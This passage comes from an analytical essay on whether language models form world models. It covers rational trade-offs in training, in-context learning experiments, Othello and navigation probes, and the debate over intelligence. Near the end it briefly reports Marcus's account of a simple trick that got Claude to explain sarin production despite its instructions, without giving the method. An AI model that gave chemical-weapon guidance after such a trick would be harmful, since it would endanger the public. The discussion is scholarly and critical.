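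Rare tasks can matter more than common ones. Suppose that after every hundred moves, the text on the long line includes a question about the walker's position, followed by the answer. A predictor that ignores the history loses about 5.6 bits on each answer, while one that tracks the position loses none. Spread over the hundred moves, this adds 0.056 bits per move to the benefit of tracking, more than three times the benefit from predicting the moves themselves. Yildirim and Paul emphasize tasks that occur frequently in training, but the total benefit of a world model depends on how often a task occurs multiplied by how much the model saves each time. A few thousand physics exams may therefore make a model of forces more useful for prediction than a much larger number of novels would.

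When Vafa and colleagues tested trained networks on the walker, the scores fell as the line grew longer, which fits this reasoning. But longer lines both reduce the benefit of a detailed model and add states to learn, so the result can't separate these two effects.

### What a model keeps when it has a goal

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) examined which parts of a situation language models represent when they have a task to complete. In the paper's game, the model has to move, grab and put down objects in a row of containers until everything matches a described arrangement. In one example, the agent is at a basket that contains a creature and a letter, and only the creature should be there at the end, so the best next action is to grab the letter.

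A representation can leave out more or less of this situation. The researchers borrowed a scale from reinforcement learning, where an abstraction merges states that are equivalent for some purpose. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best total reward still available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An abstraction that preserves the value of actions may merge two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ only if

$$Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

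A coarser abstraction merges states whenever the best action is the same.

| What the abstraction preserves | What it has to include in the example |
|---|---|
| How the world changes | Where the agent and all the objects are now, and where they should end up |
| The value of every action | Where the agent is, what it holds, what is within reach, which containers to visit and what to pick up or put down next |
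| The best next action | The letter comes next, and it is in the nearby container |

Before any training on the game, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights reached the desired arrangement in 3% of cases and Mistral in 2%. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 succeeded in 88% of cases and Mistral in 92%. The researchers then trained probes to predict each kind of information from the vector that a model uses to choose its next action. Models that played well tended to keep the information relevant to the goal and drop much of what is needed to predict how the world changes. This was also true of a model that played reasonably well without fine-tuning.

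The result fits the trade-off, but it does not show that the models had discarded the rest of the situation. The prompt describes the starting arrangement, and a transformer can attend to the prompt at every step. The vector used to pick an action therefore doesn't need to contain every object's location, and a probe of that vector may miss information that is available elsewhere in the network.

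Li, Cao and Cheung also use this scale to reinterpret Othello-GPT. The full list of legal moves determines most of the board, so a network that has to predict legal moves needs to represent nearly all of it. Its internal board may therefore reflect the demands of that task rather than a general tendency to model the world. Yildirim and Paul's proposal suggests that a model would represent the board in Othello in detail and the kitchen in a story much more sparsely.

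### When the general rule is the cheap option

Yildirim and Paul treat a detailed world model as the option that needs more resources. In some tasks it needs fewer, because the process behind the data follows a short rule and the alternative is a long list of special cases.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on such a problem. Each sequence contained up to 16 examples. In each example, the network saw eight numbers and had to predict their weighted sum, plus some random noise. The weights stayed the same throughout a sequence, so the network could infer them from earlier examples. The researchers called each set of weights a task and drew all training sequences from a fixed collection of tasks.

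A network can memorize the collection of training tasks and check which ones fit the examples so far, which gives the lowest possible training loss. Or it can estimate the weights directly from the examples with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for tasks outside the collection.

With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved as if they had memorized the collection, and they did badly on new tasks. The behavior changed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more training on the same collection made the networks rely more on memorized tasks, while above it, more training brought them closer to the general method, even though memorizing would have lowered the training loss further. The general method doesn't require storing a list of tasks, which at the threshold would contain up to 262,000 numbers.

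Changes to the networks moved the threshold in the direction that the trade-off suggests. A penalty on large weights, which discourages complicated solutions, lowered it. Making a small network wider or deeper raised it, presumably because the list took up a smaller share of the network's capacity. (Widening a larger network had no effect.)

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this pattern into a formula. One of their tasks uses $D$ urns, each with its own mix of colored balls. A training sequence lists balls drawn from a single urn, and the network predicts the next color. It can memorize the mix in every urn and work out which urn this is, or it can just count the colors drawn so far. After $N$ training steps, the formula gives the balance between the two strategies as

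$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - (K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})\ln 2$$

Here $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the losses of the general and memorizing strategies on the training tasks, and $K_G$ and $K_M$ measure their complexity. The network's predictions should be a mixture of the two strategies' predictions, in which memorizing has a share of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. The shares are equal when $\eta$ is 0, and memorizing has 88% when $\eta$ is 2.

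The first term is the benefit of memorizing, which grows with training, and the second is a fixed extra penalty for memorizing. Early in training the penalty is larger, so the network follows the simpler, general strategy. Later, the lower loss can outweigh the penalty, and the network switches to memorizing. The switch takes longer when there are more urns.

The researchers fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' behavior. They estimated complexity separately, by compressing the code and data for each strategy and taking the size of the smallest file. The formula matched the networks' predictions very well, including under conditions not used for fitting. On weighted sums, the average $R^2$ was 0.97. Wider networks had a smaller fitted penalty on complexity and memorized more.

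The two studies disagree about what happens with very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that further training only brought such networks closer to the general method, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that their urn networks drifted slowly toward memorizing even with many urns. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues allows for both outcomes, since the switch to memorizing could take an extremely long time if the two strategies make nearly the same predictions.

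These experiments are the best evidence that something like a trade-off between benefit and complexity governs what transformers learn. The networks favored the general strategy because it was simpler, and that strategy is also closer to the process that produced the tasks, so the experiments don't show that the trade-off works against world models. Larger models may therefore learn more detailed world models or just memorize more cases.

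The two strategies may also overlap. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks that could solve a task either from memory or from the examples in the prompt, and that ended up using an unexpected combination of the two. The strategies shared parts of the network, and learning one helped in some ways with learning the other. If that is common, the resources a strategy needs depend on what the network has already learned.

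### Changing the task and keeping the network

Another way to test the proposal is to train a network of the same size to predict several tokens ahead. A network that treats positions 2 and 3 on the walker's line as the same can still predict the next token equally well, but the move after next is "left" a third of the time from position 3 and only two ninths of the time from position 2. If the network also has to predict that move, merging the two positions increases its loss.

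Zhong and colleagues trained networks to find routes through a random graph with 100 points, then compared the networks' vectors for different routes that had the same destination and the same next point. The average similarity was 0.29 with ordinary next-token training and 0.44 when the networks learned to predict four tokens at a time. Predicting four tokens thus led the networks to represent equivalent histories more similarly, as a network with a coherent map should. The similarity between routes with nothing in common also rose, but only from 0.01 to 0.08.

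On the Manhattan taxi routes, predicting four tokens raised a probe's accuracy at reading the current intersection from 93% to 96%. But the network became worse at telling different situations apart. The share of its distinctions that agreed with the real map fell from 36% to 30%. On the random graph, the total probability the network gave to legal moves also fell, from 99.5% to 98.5%. Over a route of 20 steps, a network that sampled its moves from these probabilities would make no illegal moves about 74% of the time, down from 90%.

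The training task therefore affects what a network represents, as Yildirim and Paul's proposal requires. But a more demanding task did not simply make the network's map more detailed, because the task rewarded representing where routes lead, and the network partly failed to represent which streets connect.

### What a representation costs a network

A person who ignores an irrelevant obstacle saves effort. A language model doesn't save computation this way, because each token passes through the same layers and takes about the same amount of arithmetic whether the network represents everything in a room or nothing in it. If a detailed world model has a drawback, it must be something other than extra computation per token.

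Language models may form simplified world models because they have limited space. Weights and vector dimensions that encode the position of furniture are not available for grammar or celebrity birthdays. But the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five hidden processes tended to learn a simple representation even when they had unused space, which looks more like an inductive bias than a shortage.

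A model also needs data to learn a distinction, and training rarely adjusts the weights for one that seldom matters. Depth is limited too, so some computations need more successive steps than the network has layers.

A model that takes less memory can take more computation. A law of motion is short to write down, but predicting an eclipse with it takes many steps. A table of eclipses fills many pages but gives the answer at once. A network with plenty of weights and few layers may be more likely to learn the table, which is detailed without being a model of the solar system. Yildirim and Paul ask how instrumental knowledge relates to amortized inference, in which a system learns to produce directly the answers it would otherwise have to calculate each time. The network that predicted outcomes directly from pictures of water is an example of such a system.

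For models that reason in writing, the trade-off is closer to the one humans face. Each token of reasoning takes computation, so these models can save computation by leaving out details and use more when a problem requires it.

### Whether training is rational

Training only adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. It doesn't compare a detailed world model with a coarse one and choose whichever gives more benefit for the resources it uses. Yildirim and Paul acknowledge this when they call the trade-off "implicit" and warn that it is hard to control.

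"Rational" can still be a useful description of the result. Ku and colleagues compare studying language models to studying bird flight. The laws of aerodynamics help explain a wing's shape, although no bird has calculated it. Similarly, researchers can work out the ideal solution to a training task and look for differences between it and what the network does.

Whether a network's behavior is optimal depends on the assumptions. Raventós and colleagues call their networks' general strategy "non-Bayesian", because the best response to the training tasks alone would be to memorize them. Wurgaft and colleagues call much the same behavior rational, because it is best for a learner that starts out favoring simple solutions. Both descriptions are correct, but a suitable starting preference can make almost any behavior look optimal. The second description is informative only because Wurgaft and colleagues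 measured complexity independently and predicted new cases.

Training also often seems to miss the best balance between detail and resources. Chance largely determined how Li, Guo and Andreas's models tracked shuffled objects, and the ordinary model trained on the liquid-mixing game missed information that would have improved its predictions. No result could contradict the proposed trade-off if its defenders explained every such failure by saying that the better solution would have taken too much training to find.

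### Findings that would count against the proposal

The proposal's prediction is clearest when only the benefit of a world model changes. Researchers could test this with the walker on the long line. After every hundred moves, they would ask one network for the walker's position and another for the last move. If the proposal is right, the first network should need less training to track the position and should become better at predicting moves near the ends of the line. If it answered the questions but predicted moves no better, it would probably have learned a separate way to answer them. If networks of many sizes tracked the position equally well with either question, that would be evidence against the proposal.

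A network that reliably kept a detailed representation would also count against the trade-off account if the detail helped with no part of its training and took up capacity it could have used elsewhere. Networks that repeatedly failed to learn a simple model would count against the account too, if that model would have greatly reduced their loss. GPT-4's trouble with rare shift ciphers looks a little like this second case, since one short rule covers every shift. But rare ciphers contribute so little to the loss that the account may predict this failure.

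Such tests are much harder to run on ordinary text. Researchers would need to estimate how many bits a model of falling objects, for example, saves across trillions of tokens, and how much of a network it would occupy. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks. Adding passages about falling objects would make such a model more useful, but it would also supply new information about how objects fall. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to give two networks the same physical facts and vary only how often predicting the next word depends on those facts.

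## What the evidence means for claims about intelligence

Much of the interest in world models comes from the hope of settling whether language models are intelligent. Sutskever infers from accurate prediction that a model has learned how the world works. Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argue that language models fall well short of human intelligence because they lack adequate world models. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense.

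A world model isn't enough to make a system intelligent. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus gives two examples of world models. A video game keeps an exact record of where every character is, and a wandering ant tracks its position well enough to walk straight home. Nobody thinks the video game is intelligent. The dispute is about whether intelligence requires a world model and, if so, what kind.

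### From good prediction to understanding

Sutskever describes text as "a projection of the world", from which a network learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of people and their circumstances. But a projection loses information, so two different hidden processes can produce text with the same statistics, just as a ball and a coin can cast the same round shadow. The evidence also supports "usable" better than "compressed" or "abstract". Othello-GPT's representation of the board is usable, since changing it changes the network's moves. It is less clear whether the network's knowledge of the game is compressed or abstract, because it seems to rely on many rules that each cover a small part of the board.

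*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a reason why next-token prediction may be an inefficient way to learn about the world. A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of items by making the vector for one predictable from the vector for the other. If each pair consisted of two people's descriptions of the same street, the descriptions would mainly have the street in common. In next-token training, each pair is the beginning of a document and its continuation, which also share an author and a style. The paper suggests that language models therefore use part of their vectors to represent style, and come to resemble vision models mainly by growing larger. It presents this argument as heuristic because next-token prediction only partly fits the theory.

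The same paper describes what happens at the lowest possible loss. If $h(c)$ is the vector from which a model predicts the token after context $c$, and $w_y$ is the output vector for token $y$, then

$$h(c) \cdot w_y = \log P(y \mid c) + b(c)$$

where $b(c)$ depends only on the context. Contexts that call for the same next token therefore gather around that token's vector, whatever they describe. This resembles the next-token coarsening in Vafa and colleagues' experiments, although it applies only to the final vectors, and earlier layers may preserve more.

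People have also done much of the compressing. A physics textbook gives Newton's law of gravity in one line, so a model that applies the law may have learned it from that line rather than from thousands of descriptions of falling objects. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the more information about the world language already contains, the weaker the case that a model has formed a compact representation of its own. The network trained on planetary positions, without any text stating the law, predicted orbits well but did not find the law.

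### "Just a next-token predictor"

The opposite argument also starts from the fact that developers train language models to predict tokens. It concludes that predicting tokens is all a model does, so it can't reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which fits because the argument only redescribes the model in terms of its training objective. The argument fails even for a base model, because the objective determines which outputs get a low loss but not what the network computes to produce them.

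Suppose a text lists the items and prices on a restaurant bill and stops just before the total. A model that predicts the total may have added up the prices. If so, it both predicted the next token and added, just as someone who signs a contract also moves a pen. Whether the model added depends on its internal workings, which researchers can investigate by testing it on new bills and by intervening on its computations.

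Hussain and colleagues call dismissals of this kind "Justaism" and want critics to say which capacity is missing. They add that language models are arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. That makes the models useful to psychologists, but it isn't evidence that the models think as people do, since a statistical model can predict what shoppers will buy without wanting anything.

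Some skeptics avoid the fallacy by making a testable claim about trained models. Millière and Buckner describe one such view, on which language models interpolate, meaning they succeed on cases similar enough to their training examples and fail unpredictably elsewhere. GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers supported this view, but o1 did much better on the same ciphers, which weakened it. The view is hard to test more broadly because there is no agreed measure of how similar two problems are.

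### LeCun's alternative to language models

LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have written that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. In 2022 LeCun proposed building systems around a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Given an observation and a possible action, a JEPA would predict an internal summary of what the system would observe next. A robot could predict that pushing a cup will tip it over, without predicting every drop of the spill, and could compare several actions before choosing one. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting instead that a world model will form by itself in networks trained on enough video, 3D simulations and other data besides text.

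Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, rejects the choice between language models and world models. In the reinforcement-learning sense, a world model has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for getting from one state to the next. Dubois treats the text so far as the state $s$ and the choice of a token as the action $a$. The rule simply adds the token to the text:

$$T(s, a) = s\,a$$

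Language models are then a special case of world models, with an unusually restricted kind of state.

The definition settles little because a program that chose tokens at random would also meet it, with the same states, actions and rule. Dubois acknowledges that the rule is trivial and that everything a language model has learned lies in how it chooses tokens. Dubois has to rely on the experiments on Othello, chess and geography to show that this choice depends on a representation of the world.

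Those experiments answer part of LeCun's objection by showing that a language model's internal activity can represent a state that no token describes, even though its inputs and outputs are tokens. Dubois identifies several training methods between next-token prediction and a JEPA. A network can learn to predict several tokens at once, a summary of the text still to come, or its own next vector. Teoh and colleagues got more coherent street maps with the last method. All of these methods can use ordinary text, whereas the kind of JEPA LeCun wants needs records of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. Dubois estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with ten trillion tokens of text.

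LeCun and Browning's claim about language alone is hard to test on today's leading systems, because they learn from more than language. Gemini 3 Pro's training data included video, and most systems go through reinforcement learning. Impressive results from such systems therefore can't refute the claim.

### Missing models as an explanation of mistakes

Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of things in some part of the world. Examples include a customer database and the representation of the board in a conventional chess program. He argues that language models have nothing like this, and that the lack explains many of their mistakes. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but sometimes made that move in a game. It called the American comedian Harry Shearer British, although his Wikipedia page gives his birthplace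 as Los Angeles. Grok 3 kept playing tic-tac-toe after losing to Marcus, because it failed to detect his three in a row.

Marcus is right that nobody can open up a language model and find the entry for Harry Shearer, but a network can learn to represent a game board without a programmer building that in. Marcus wrote in 2025 that Othello was the only solid case of a world model he had seen, and that as far as he knew nobody had found one in a more complicated game. Karvonen had found one in chess in 2024, in a network that learned only from game records. ChatGPT's illegal moves therefore don't show that training on text can't produce a model of the board, though they are good evidence that ChatGPT had no reliable one.

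The explanation of hallucinations is also incomplete. A database returns nothing for a name it doesn't contain, while a language model can always continue the text. But recent models differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer, and much of the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them to handle uncertainty.

Marcus may also be holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* suggests that humans have "complicated messy thought patterns" that approximate a formal world model when they work well. If so, people and language models may both lack the tidy data structures of a chess program and differ in how well they approximate a formal world model.

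### Doing more with less

Mitchell questions the quality of the models inside language models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. But she compares its many local rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, and points out that the rules couldn't easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. She suspects that limited memory, speed and energy, along with changing surroundings, force people to form abstract models. A large network has room for far more special cases. The experiments on memorizing and generalizing fit this idea, because wider networks memorized more. Mitchell suggests that developers may need to put similar limits on machines to make them think more abstractly.

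Krakauer and colleagues, who include Mitchell, build this idea into a definition of intelligence. A calculator is capable, they argue, but not intelligent, because it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. Intelligence means doing "more with less", as physicists do with the inverse square law. The idea that a quantity falls off as

$$\frac{1}{r^2}$$

with distance $r$ applies to gravity, electric force and sound. Doing "more with more" means handling each new case with a new rule, and they think language models have at best shown capabilities of this sort.

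Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned pairs of symbols whose correct matches depended on a hidden context. Through trial and error, both developed a similar pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. But people could also acquire the pattern within minutes from spoken instructions. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown a language model doing this. Models do follow new rules given in a prompt, which is similar behavior, but a proper comparison would require probing a model's activity before and after the instruction.

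*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) argues that much of human thinking would fail this test. In a 1980 study, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several mined roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumor with radiation without harming healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. In one version, only 3 of 15 people thought of this without being told that the story was relevant.

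Experts also depend heavily on familiar cases. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov concludes that if we call this kind of expertise intelligent in people, we should say the same of a machine made up of millions of specialized skills, which he calls an "archipelago of experts".

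The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. When researchers told people to use the story as a hint, 76% found at least part of the solution in one experiment, and everyone did in another. That one-sentence hint was enough for most people to apply an idea from warfare to medicine, which is the flexibility that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. But Kilov does show that their standard is too strict to apply to every intelligent act. A doctor who recognizes a disease from thousands of earlier cases is using intelligence, even if the doctor applies no general principle.

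### Mathematics as a test

Krakauer and colleagues used mathematics to illustrate the difference. They wrote that a gifted mathematician is clearly more than "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and is closer to an analogy-making system with rather poor calculators. They also quoted Henri Poincaré's remark that mathematics is "the art of giving the same name to different things".

A short proof is a clear case of doing more with less. Adding up the first few odd numbers always gives a square: 1 + 3 is 4, and 1 + 3 + 5 is 9. A calculator can confirm this for one sum after another but can never finish. A proof covers every case at once, because adding the next odd number to $n^2$ always gives the next square:

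$$n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)^2$$

When a language model writes a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, it can't be repeating an earlier proof. "It just predicts tokens" is a weak objection, since those tokens make up the proof. A skeptic could still object that the model combined known techniques and so stayed close to its training examples. That is hard to assess without a measure of similarity, and human mathematicians also combine known techniques.

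Such a proof is weaker evidence about whether the model itself does more with less. A compact result can come from a wasteful search, and a finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. Kilov describes human creativity similarly, as producing many ideas of which a few survive. But the search can't be completely blind, because random text would practically never contain a proof.

A mathematical proof is not evidence about worldly knowledge, because Yildirim and Paul restrict the term to knowledge of real things and processes. Numbers are neither, so even a human mathematician who understands a proof has no worldly knowledge of the theorem. A language model might have an internal representation whose parts are related in the same way as the mathematical objects, but researchers would have to look for it with probes and edits.

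The case for instrumental knowledge is better. A model can be paired with a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its language. A model that wrote a hundred false proofs for every correct one would be a poor instrument by itself, but an excellent one with a checker that rejects the false ones. Whether the knowledge then belongs to the model or to the model and checker together depends on what counts as the instrument, which Paul's three conditions don't specify.

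A proof from one of today's leading models also cannot show what next-token prediction achieves alone. These models go through later training, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning especially well because a computer can check the answers. The ability to write proofs may depend on both stages, and a finished proof doesn't show how much each contributed.

Physics is closer to knowledge of the world. In Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs*, Marcus wrote that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that fail at a large Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. The puzzle is a doubtful test of understanding, because with eight rings and three pegs it takes at least 255 moves, and someone who understands the method perfectly could still make a mistake. Marcus could reply that physics also requires long calculations without error.

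### Ability without a human-like world model

In more recent work on knowledge in animals and machines, Paul argues that sophisticated abilities do not require human-like world models. An ant, for example, finds its way home across unfamiliar ground by keeping a running estimate of its position, which contains far less than a person's picture of the same landscape. A language model might likewise do difficult things with representations that leave out most of what people would notice, or that organize it in ways people would find strange.

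Richens, Everitt and Abel conclude in *General agents need world models* that any sufficiently general agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Paul's view and their theorem can both be correct, because the theorem covers only the predictions that an outsider can calculate from what the agent does. A huge collection of local rules could yield the right predictions without containing anything like a person's idea of objects and forces.

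Whether a system has a human-like world model may be a poor test of what it can do. Finding only heuristics inside a model would be a reason to expect it to struggle in unfamiliar situations, but not a reason to assume that it couldn't prove a theorem or break into a computer network.

### Adding explicit world models

People may still want AI systems to have world models that humans can read. Yildirim and Paul end their article by proposing that developers add explicit ones. Language models are hard to inspect, they sometimes make things up, and their values might change unexpectedly. Engineers and users could examine, correct and constrain an explicit world model.

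*From Word Models to World Models*, which Yildirim and Paul cite, outlines one such design. A language model translates ordinary sentences into a formal language for describing uncertain situations, and a separate program draws the conclusions. If asked about balancing a sphere on a cube, such a system could write a description of the two objects and run it through a physics simulator. "Ball" and "box" would produce the same description as "sphere" and "cube", so the answer wouldn't depend on the choice of words. A user could check the description for mistakes, such as the cube being on top. An engineer could add a rule that a robot's arm must stay at least 30 centimeters away from any person, and the program could reject plans that break it.

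One obstacle is covering enough of the world. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU used a hand-built model of a tabletop to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. But according to Quanta Magazine, such models didn't work in realistic settings, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s. Language models may now be able to do much of the building. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote out the rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3. Someone would still have to check that the models they write are accurate, because a theory can be explicit, easy to inspect and wrong, as Ptolemy's astronomy was.

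The translation into the formal language is another weak point, because an ordinary language model does it. If the model takes "pen" in "the box was in the pen" to mean a writing instrument, the simulator will correctly calculate the consequences of the wrong situation. Using a separate program makes the reasoning visible but doesn't guarantee that it starts from the right facts.

Values are harder to write down than physical quantities. A physical model contains the position of a robot's arm but has no variable for honesty or harm. Marcus describes how a simple trick got Claude to explain how to make the nerve agent sarin despite instructions not to help with chemical weapons, and he attributes this to the lack of a model connecting words to human biology. Such a model might help a system recognize that a substance is dangerous, but it wouldn't help the system determine whether the person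 asking is a toxicologist.

An explicit model also constrains a system only if the system has to follow it. Balogh and Jelasity found chess networks whose board representations could be read but seemed to have no effect on their moves, and a language model might similarly run a simulator without using the result. Developers could block every action that doesn't pass a check against the explicit model, but the system could then do only what the model covers.

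The idea can work well in mathematics. If Lean accepts a proof, people can trust the result without understanding how the model that wrote it works internally. They only have to trust Lean and confirm that the theorem it checked is the one they meant. Physical actions have no equivalent of Lean. A simulator can confirm that a robot's plan is safe in a simulated kitchen, but someone still has to check whether the real kitchen matches the simulation.
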